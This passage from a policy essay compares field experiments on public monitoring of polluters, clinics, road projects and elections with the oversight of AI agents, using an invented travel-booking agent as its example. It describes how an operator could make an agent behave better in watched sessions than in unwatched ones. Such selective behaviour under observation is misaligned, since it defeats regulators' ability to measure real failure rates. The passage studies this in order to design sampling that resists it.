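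Ichino and Schündeln avoided this problem by also randomly choosing whole constituencies to receive no observers. In constituencies with observers, the number of registered voters grew about one-sixth less in watched areas than in unwatched ones. Part of that gap came from registrations that appeared to have moved to nearby areas. But the rolls also grew less in constituencies with observers than in those without, so the observers prevented some irregularities.

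Displacement is more likely when one organisation controls both the watched and the unwatched places. A Ghanaian party could send its supporters to another registration centre, but a Chinese factory could not shift its pollution to a competitor. A company that runs an AI agent is more like the party, because it controls every session.

### Four conditions for success

The cases differ in whether citizens had a clear standard, data they could read, an authority that responded, and a way to impose consequences for violations.

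| Case | Clear standard | Data citizens could read | Authority that responded | Cost to the violator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public complaints | Legal limits | Hourly readings | Regulator under public pressure | Inspection, possible fine or closure | 62% fewer violations |
| China, private complaints | Legal limits | Hourly readings | Regulator under little pressure | The same in law, less likely in practice | 24% fewer violations |
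| Uganda, earlier trial | Patients' rights, comparison with other clinics | Report cards | Mainly the clinic staff | Local disapproval | About 33% fewer child deaths |
| Uganda, later trial | Patients' rights, comparison with other clinics | Report cards, but not the causes of failures | Officials at some meetings | Very little | No fall in child deaths |
| Indonesia, participation | Accounts must match the work | Wages easy to check, materials hard | Village meeting, often run by the elite | Embarrassment, delayed funds | No significant change |
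| Indonesia, audits | Accounts must match the work | Findings read aloud | Government auditors | Embarrassment, repayment | Missing spending down 8 points |
| Brazil, audits | Federal spending rules | Reports online | Prosecutors, police and courts | Legal action, lost votes | 8% less corruption |
| Shared resources | Local rules on use | Monitors' reports | The community itself | Neighbours' disapproval | Modestly lower use |

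The two Chinese rows are the clearest evidence that a responsive authority matters. Both groups of plants faced the same standard, data collection and legal penalties, and differed only in how visible the complaints against them were. Many violations had gone unpunished for years despite good data.

The earlier Ugandan trial doesn't fit the four conditions well, because it produced one of the largest effects in the table even though residents had little formal power over the staff. Local disapproval may have been enough when care was so poor that small efforts saved lives. The trial may also have overestimated the effect. The four conditions are a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the cases are few and differ in many other ways, and no experiment has varied all four conditions separately.

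Monitoring also seems to work better when violators can easily comply, because pressure on people who lack the means to improve is likely to produce excuses. Chinese plants only had to switch on equipment they already owned, whereas Ugandan nurses could not supply medicines that the government had failed to send.

### How well the comparison fits AI agents

A clear standard is the easiest condition to carry over to AI. The invented travel agent's limit of 1 failure per 1,000 sessions is about as definite as a limit on sulphur dioxide, but many other goals for AI agents, such as giving balanced advice, are much less definite.

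Readable data are largely missing. No law requires the travel company to publish an hourly rate of missing labels. The Chinese system also shows that trustworthy public data takes a lot of work. The ministry publishes the list of plants that must have meters, so a local official cannot drop one unnoticed. It chooses the team that installs the equipment, requires cameras beside it and has it inspected at least monthly. The equivalent for an agent would be a recorder that an independent firm installs where offers reach the customer's screen, and regular checks that it captures every session.

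#### Speed and frequent updates

The physical evidence in these experiments stayed in place, so Olken's engineers could dig up a road months after the builders had left. A session with an AI agent is over in minutes and may leave nothing for an outsider to examine unless someone recorded it.

Procedures designed for factories are also slow for overseeing AI. Chinese regulators have to confirm a violation on site, warn the plant and give it a month to improve before they can impose a large penalty. If the travel agent omitted labels in 1 per cent of its sessions, it would fail another 10,000 times in that month. A regulator could reasonably set a much shorter deadline, because restoring a label takes less time than repairing a factory.

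Frequent updates make it harder to know what a finding describes. If the company changed the agent every week and observers spread 3,000 random checks over a month, they would see only about 750 sessions with each version. Finding no failures in one version would, by the rule of three, exclude only failure rates above 0.4 per cent, which is four times the limit. The administrator can avoid needing 3,000 checks per version by applying the measure to the whole month's service, across all versions. It should still record the version used in every session and take extra samples after a major change, so that the monthly average doesn't hide one bad release.

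#### Private and personalised behaviour

People who live near a factory breathe the same air and can complain together, which worried Chinese regulators. Each customer of the travel agent, by contrast, sees only one screen and may not know that anything is missing from it. The Indonesian results suggest that customers who do notice a problem are likely to pursue an overcharge on their own bill, as the road workers checked their own wages, but ignore a missing label that harms everyone slightly. An administrator can partly make up for the lack of shared experience by publishing the total, for instance that 10,000 customers saw unlabelled offers last month.

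Personalisation also makes displacement easy. Ghanaian parties had to move people between registration centres, but software needs only a rule that treats some sessions differently. Drawing a random sample from all real sessions after they have ended prevents this. A few thousand random checks would be enough to reveal the travel agent's overall failure rate, while the auditors in Indonesia had to visit every village to make inspection certain.

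#### Who would respond, and at what cost

In China, each plant had a local regulator with a legal duty to investigate it and a social media account that citizens could tag. For many faults in AI agents, no authority has such a clear duty. The 62 per cent reduction also depended on regulators whose careers could end over a protest, and publicity may be less effective where officials do not fear unrest. The figure is therefore not a forecast for other countries or for AI.

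Some faults would be harder to fix than others. The travel company could restore its labels almost at once, just as the factories could switch on their filters, though it would lose some income. But if the agent gave false information about visas, its operator might not know how to prevent every error. Pressure alone would then achieve as little as it did in clinics without medicines, and a regulator would do better to make the operator remove the feature or send customers to an official source.

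#### Testing the idea on AI agents

An administrator could test how well public pressure works by copying the Chinese design. It would identify booking agents that fail the same measure, assign them at random to a public complaint, a private complaint or no complaint, and check a fresh random sample of each agent's sessions three months later. The trial would have to exclude faults that endanger people, because withholding a warning for the sake of a comparison would be wrong.

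Finding enough agents would be difficult. If 60 per cent of agents would still break the measure after three months without a complaint, a trial with about 100 agents in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 40 per cent. The same chance of detecting a fall to 50 per cent would require nearly 400 in each group. The Chinese experiment had 24,620 plants, while the 2025 AI Agent Index covered only 30 widely used agents of every kind. Dividing one agent's customers into groups would provide larger numbers, but the operator could improve its service for the customers under watch and neglect the rest, much as the parties in Ghana moved to unwatched areas.
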